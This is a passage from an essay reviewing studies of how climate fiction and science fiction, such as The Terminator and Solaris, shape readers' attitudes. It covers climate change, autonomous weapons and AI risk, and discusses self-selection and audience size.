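Studies of climate fiction are the closest thing to a test of how stories about natural systems affect readers, and researchers have measured how long the effects last. In *Environmental Literature as Persuasion*, Schneider-Mayerson, Gustafson and colleagues (2020) gave people one of three short stories. Paolo Bacigalupi's "The Tamarisk Hunter" is set in a future America ruined by drought. Helen Simpson's "In-Flight Entertainment" is a realistic present-day story about people who avoid thinking about climate change. The comparison group read an unrelated story by David Foster Wallace.

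Readers of either climate story became more worried that climate change would harm them and future generations, and gave it a higher priority. They also expected more droughts, poverty and refugees. These effects were small to medium, and none was still statistically significant when the researchers contacted the same people a month later.

That doesn't prove that the effect had disappeared, since a small effect could remain but be too weak to detect. The effect of a longer story might also last longer. Schneider-Mayerson, in *Does Climate Fiction Make a Difference?*, regards the effect of one short story as a lower limit, because people in ordinary life read whole novels and hear the same message from many sources. This is plausible, but the experiment didn't test it. Another study, *Climate Fiction, Real Impact*, used an episode of the television drama *Madam Secretary* and found that the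 effects declined but often lasted seven to ten days.

Only one of the two climate stories is set in a ruined landscape, yet they had similar effects, so the subject seems to have mattered more than the setting. According to Empirical Ecocriticism's *Article on the First Experimental Test*, many of the effects depended on how absorbed readers felt and sometimes on how much they identified with the characters. Readers of *Solaris* can identify with the psychologist Kelvin, but hardly with the ocean.

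The comparison with AI has limits. Both climate stories are openly about climate change, whereas nobody in *Solaris* mentions that the ocean might stand for a machine. Readers would have to make that connection themselves or get it from someone else, such as a teacher or columnist. The participants were also all Americans classed as "concerned" or "cautious" about climate change, so the experiment can't show how such stories affect people who dismiss it.

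Stories can also have effects that their authors didn't want. Bacigalupi's novel *The Water Knife* shows desperate people fighting over water in a future Arizona. Some readers felt sympathy for the migrants, as the author intended. But one reader, who called himself very liberal, was frightened of what such people might do to him for an hour of running water. Barbara Kingsolver's novel *Flight Behavior* made a teacher in Texas reconsider her values, and she then switched to recyclable shopping bags. A novel about AI could easily lead to a similarly small change in a reader's behavior, such as being more polite to a chatbot.

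### Fans and everyone else

The best-known evidence on science fiction fans concerns their opinions about autonomous weapons, which can choose and attack targets without a human decision. Campaigners for a ban call these weapons "killer robots", and opponents of a ban accuse the campaigners of using films to frighten the public. Young and Carpenter tested this in 2018 on a representative sample of 1,000 Americans, and describe the results on Good Authority, a political science site.

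The researchers asked all participants which films and series they had seen from a list of popular ones, including several with killer robots. Half the participants, chosen at random, answered this before the questions about weapons, so that they had science fiction in mind, and the rest answered it afterwards. They also varied whether the questions called the weapons "killer robots".

Neither the label nor the reminder had a significant effect on the sample as a whole. But people who had seen a lot of science fiction were more opposed to autonomous weapons, and only among the most devoted fans was this opposition stronger if the film questions came first. When people explained in their own words why they feared handing such decisions to machines, few mentioned science fiction.

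The experiment varied only the order and wording of the questions and showed nobody a film, so the result for the reminder is evidence about the effect of reminding fans of films they already knew. The link between watching many films and opposing the weapons could have other causes. The experiment therefore gives little support to the idea that science fiction created the public's fear, but it can't rule out that decades of films contributed.

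Some surveys have linked science fiction consumption to greater support for technology. In a 2024 survey of 1,015 American adults, those who watched more science fiction were more supportive of developing ways to upload minds and make other planets habitable. Brewer, Bingaman and colleagues (2022), in *Media Use, Interpersonal Communication, and Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence*, found a similar link between science fiction consumption and support for AI. The genre includes both hostile AIs such as Skynet and friendly robots such as Mosscap, so it doesn't necessarily push its audience in one direction.

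Any comparison between fans and other people is affected by self-selection, because people choose what they watch. Suppose that 200 people in a town of 1,000 worry about AI, and that a new series about murderous machines changes nobody's mind. If 60 percent of the worried people watch it, but only 30 percent of the rest, the audience is 120 worried people and 240 others. A survey would then find that a third of viewers are worried, compared with one in eight non-viewers, and the series would look persuasive even though it had no effect.

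Real audiences select themselves. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports on people who attended a talk and discussion at Harvard about whether AI could cause human extinction or a comparable disaster. Their median estimate of the risk from advanced AI developed unimpeded was already 50 percent before the event. Afterwards it was 70 percent, and estimates changed more among people who had known less about the subject. The event wasn't fiction and had no comparison group, but people who found the idea silly probably didn't attend.

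Readers of climate fiction follow the same pattern. Schneider-Mayerson surveyed 161 of them and found that they were younger, more liberal and more concerned about climate change than people who didn't read it. The subject is usually clear from covers and blurbs, so sceptics can avoid these books. He therefore advises writers who want to reach other readers not to market their stories as climate fiction.

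A landscape story like *Solaris* can reach readers who would never pick up a book about AI risk, because nobody would avoid it out of tiredness with hearing about AI. But those readers may also finish it without thinking about AI at all.

### From stories to politics

No experiment can expose one country to forty years of stories about killer robots and another to forty years of stories about thinking oceans. A natural comparison is also hard to find. Hungary might have had its own tradition of stories about machines, but the students in Budapest mentioned no Hungarian works, and Vicsek and Pinter describe popular culture there as dominated by Hollywood.

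Researchers can at least study how particular campaigns use stories. In *Rethinking the Political Science Fiction Nexus*, Carpenter writes that scholars often assert a link between popular culture and world politics but seldom study it empirically. She interviewed leading campaigners against autonomous weapons and attended their events. In a separate article, she reports that calling the movement the "Campaign to Stop Killer Robots" made no difference to public support for its cause. The name did seem to affect media coverage. A story might therefore influence politics by getting a subject into the newspapers, even if it changes nobody's opinion.

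Fiction can also affect what people consider acceptable in politics. In three experiments, *It's the End of the World and They Know It* (2018) found that dystopian stories made people more willing to justify radical political action, especially violence. The stories didn't reduce people's trust in politics or their belief that they could influence it, which counts against the idea that bleak fiction generally makes people passive. But the effect may depend on the main character having a government to rebel against, as in *The Hunger Games*, and Kelvin in *Solaris* has none.

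Vicsek and Pinter propose a slower influence. They argue that people need detailed pictures of good futures to work towards them, and that films mainly show bad ones. Their students did describe the bad futures in more detail. Whether this affects how people vote or what governments do is still a guess, and people have demanded many reforms without first seeing the result in a film.

The same films could also make people less concerned. Vicsek and Pinter suggest that someone may dismiss a real danger because it sounds like a film. A student who thinks machine takeovers are two centuries away has little reason to raise them with a politician now. If films have this effect, science fiction could make the risks of AI better known while making them seem less urgent.

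### Do the oceans and wildernesses reach enough people?

Stories about machine landscapes can change public opinion directly only if enough people encounter them, and *The Terminator* is far better known. In the 2019 German survey, 76 percent of respondents knew the name, which would mean more than 50 million people if that holds for German adults generally. *Horizon Zero Dawn*, probably the most widely seen of the works about machine landscapes, had sold just over 20 million copies worldwide by November 2021.

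These figures give only a rough idea of the gap, because they compare people who know a name with people who bought a game. Many people who know the Terminator have never watched the films. One Budapest student said, "I haven't seen Terminator, and even I am influenced by it." A buyer of *Horizon Zero Dawn* may spend dozens of hours among its machines, which could affect their views more than a joke about Skynet would.

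Audience size still matters a great deal. Suppose half of a country's adults have seen a *Terminator* film and 2 percent have played *Horizon Zero Dawn*, and each work shifts its audience's opinion by 0.11 standard deviations, the average from the everyday settings. The films would then move the country's average opinion by 0.055 standard deviations and the game by about 0.002. To match the films' influence, the game would need to affect each player 25 times as strongly as the films affect each viewer, a far larger effect than any in the experiments.

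The Budapest interviews suggest that even a popular story about a machine-run environment may not leave people picturing one. Several students mentioned *WALL-E*, and one used it to describe people "sitting at home all day" with nothing useful to do, but she didn't mention the ship that looks after them.

A small audience can still matter if the right person is in it. Amodei's essay borrowed its title from Brautigan's poem and has probably had many more readers than the poem's 1,500 free copies did, but it doesn't mention the deer in the poem.
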